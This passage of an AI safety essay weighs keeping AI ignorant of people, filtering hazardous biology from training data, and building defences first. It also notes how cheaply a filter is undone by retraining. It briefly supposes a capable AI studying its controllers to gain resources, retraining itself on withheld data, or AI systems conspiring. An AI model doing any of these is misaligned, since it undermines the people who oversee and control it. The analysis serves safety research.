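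An AI without a human model also can't foresee how society will react. It might design an excellent vaccine without predicting that people would refuse it, or a defensive weapon without predicting that a rival state would attack before the weapon was finished. People would have to do this part of the planning, so the AI could help only with plans that people were able to devise. In the exchange about nanotechnology, one participant questioned whether anyone could design the technology for a pivotal act without thinking about minds.

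The proposal also makes some kinds of oversight harder. If people check only an AI's results, such as whether a bridge design can carry its load, the AI learns little about the people checking. If they also judge how it reached those results, it learns what they regard as good reasoning. Shah conceded this to Garrabrant but still preferred close oversight because he thought it much more likely to work. Garrabrant acknowledged the risk that an AI that had learned to reason without human guidance might reason in an alien way that people found harder to understand.

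Both men agreed that an AI's ignorance of people could only be a temporary safeguard. A sufficiently capable AI that wanted more resources would have a reason to study the people who controlled those resources, and might learn quickly. A malicious owner could also make up for the AI's lack of social skill, as when a person uses an AI to build a weapon.

Competition may be a bigger obstacle than any of these. A reader commenting on Arbital's page wrote that it would be "shocking" if people accepted such a large loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. The reader also doubts that the restriction would help much, since an AI that becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people must already have something deeply wrong with it. That is a fair criticism of ignorance as the only safeguard, but it is less convincing when ignorance is an extra one, because overseers have a better chance of finding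 the flaw in an AI that can't manipulate them.

AI companies already build systems that learn about people. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that chatbots such as ChatGPT learn mostly from human text, including chat room conversations. By 2026 such systems could beat expert debaters in typed arguments. A developer who wanted an AI ignorant of people would probably have to start again with very different data. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training in virtual worlds.

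Programs such as AlphaZero, which mastered Go by playing against itself, show that this can work when a computer can generate the problems and score the answers. Shah took AlphaFold as evidence that narrow scientific systems are possible too, but he would have bet against building a general scientific reasoner this way, because learning reasoning from people is so much easier. He favoured a milder policy of steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. An AI developed under this policy would still know about people, but its skill at persuading them might grow more slowly.

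### Filtering hazardous science out of training data

Researchers have tested a related method with the opposite aim, removing dangerous knowledge of biology and leaving knowledge of people alone. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). A program that needed little computing power flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. The strictest version of the filter discarded all the flagged documents, about 8% of those in the main stage of training. Another version, used in a later stage, passed the flagged documents to a second program that judged whether the content was hazardous.

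The filtered models did much worse on questions that stood in for dangerous biological knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted up to 10,000 rounds of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing kind of material. That was more than ten times as much as models resisted when their developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

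That is only about 0.05% of the text in the models' original training data. The models could also use hazardous information that somebody gave them, for instance through a search tool. No combination of safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood both retraining and supplied information.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, come closer to testing whether filtering can change the order. They trained models of different sizes on protein sequences, with and without proteins from viruses, and tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. The scores below measure agreement with laboratory results, and a perfect score is 1:

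| | Gain from smallest to largest model, unfiltered | Gain when filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Viral proteins | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Other proteins | 0.232 | 0.231 |

Filtering therefore reduced the growth of one skill to about a third of normal and hardly affected a closely related one. The true figure for viral proteins could be anywhere from 13% to 60%. Most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, and some others showed almost none. But this is good evidence that developers can hold back a chosen skill while the rest of a model improves.

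Filtering the training data can't hold a capability back for long if somebody else has the model and the missing data. Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost performance of their largest filtered model with about $80 of computing time. They estimate that reversing the filter of O'Brien and colleagues would also cost less than $100 if suitable data were available. The cost of restoring performance rose with model size, roughly in proportion between the two largest protein models. If that continued, restoring a model a thousand times larger would cost about $80,000, which a well-funded group could easily afford.

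Filtering is more useful when a company keeps the model on its own computers, because outsiders can't retrain it. But the company can still decide later to train the model on the missing data. An AI that did the company's research could also retrain itself or teach its successor, if it excelled at AI research and had access to that data. Filtering therefore lets people choose the order only while they control both the models and the data.

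Neither experiment tested whether developers could withhold knowledge of people, which would be much harder. O'Brien and colleagues could discard 8% of their documents and still have plenty left. But almost any document reveals something about how people think, since even chemists write papers to convince their readers. An AI with internet access could also look up whatever its developers had left out.

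According to Maiwald and colleagues, companies already use filtering widely in the models they release. If it works, it delays the danger from biology but does not slow manipulation. Filtering therefore makes manipulation or hacking more likely to become dangerous first, whereas Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to hold back manipulation. Delaying biology may still be the better choice, because a released disease is harder to reverse than most kinds of influence.

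### Building the defences first

Another approach leaves the AI's mix of skills alone and changes the order in which its products arrive. Bostrom calls this differential technological development, in which people speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. In the threshold model, this raises the level at which a skill becomes dangerous, and does so before any AI reaches that level.

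Drexler recommends something similar in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*. Yudkowsky had asked what relatively weak AI systems could do to stop a stronger one from destroying the world six months later. Drexler answered that they could excel at limited tasks in engineering, planning and testing defences against simulated attacks. People could use them to build physical defences before any hostile AI was powerful enough to interfere. A stronger AI would then have few resources to carry out whatever it planned.

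Drexler's plan allows AI systems to know about people. Planning against an intelligent attacker even requires some understanding of minds, which Yudkowsky wanted to exclude. Rather than on ignorance, Drexler relies on using many different systems, which he thinks would find it hard to conspire. One participant in the exchange doubted that careful developers could build such specialised systems in time, and guessed that doing so would take at least 100 times the resources that go into general-purpose AI.

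A defence also has to be ready before attackers catch up. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that models anyone can download lag six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. If defenders get a new model nine months before attackers have anything comparable, and take two months to find and fix a set of software flaws, they finish with seven months to spare. A vaccine factory that takes three years to build would open 27 months too late, unless work on it began long before the model existed. This favours using restricted access to protect software, as OpenAI does with Astra, but biology needs preparations that start before better AI arrives, such as factories, stocks of protective equipment and monitoring for outbreaks.

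Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that could make it easier to give defenders a head start. During training, developers concentrate the hazardous knowledge in a small part of the model, which they can then remove. They could give the complete version to vetted defenders and the reduced version to everyone else without training two models, but somebody could still steal the complete one.

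Manipulation is the hardest skill to prepare for in this way, because nobody can fix a flaw in human judgement once and send the repair to everyone, as a software company can with its product. The most promising defences are institutional checks, such as requiring a second person's approval. Governments could introduce these now, without waiting for AI to invent anything.
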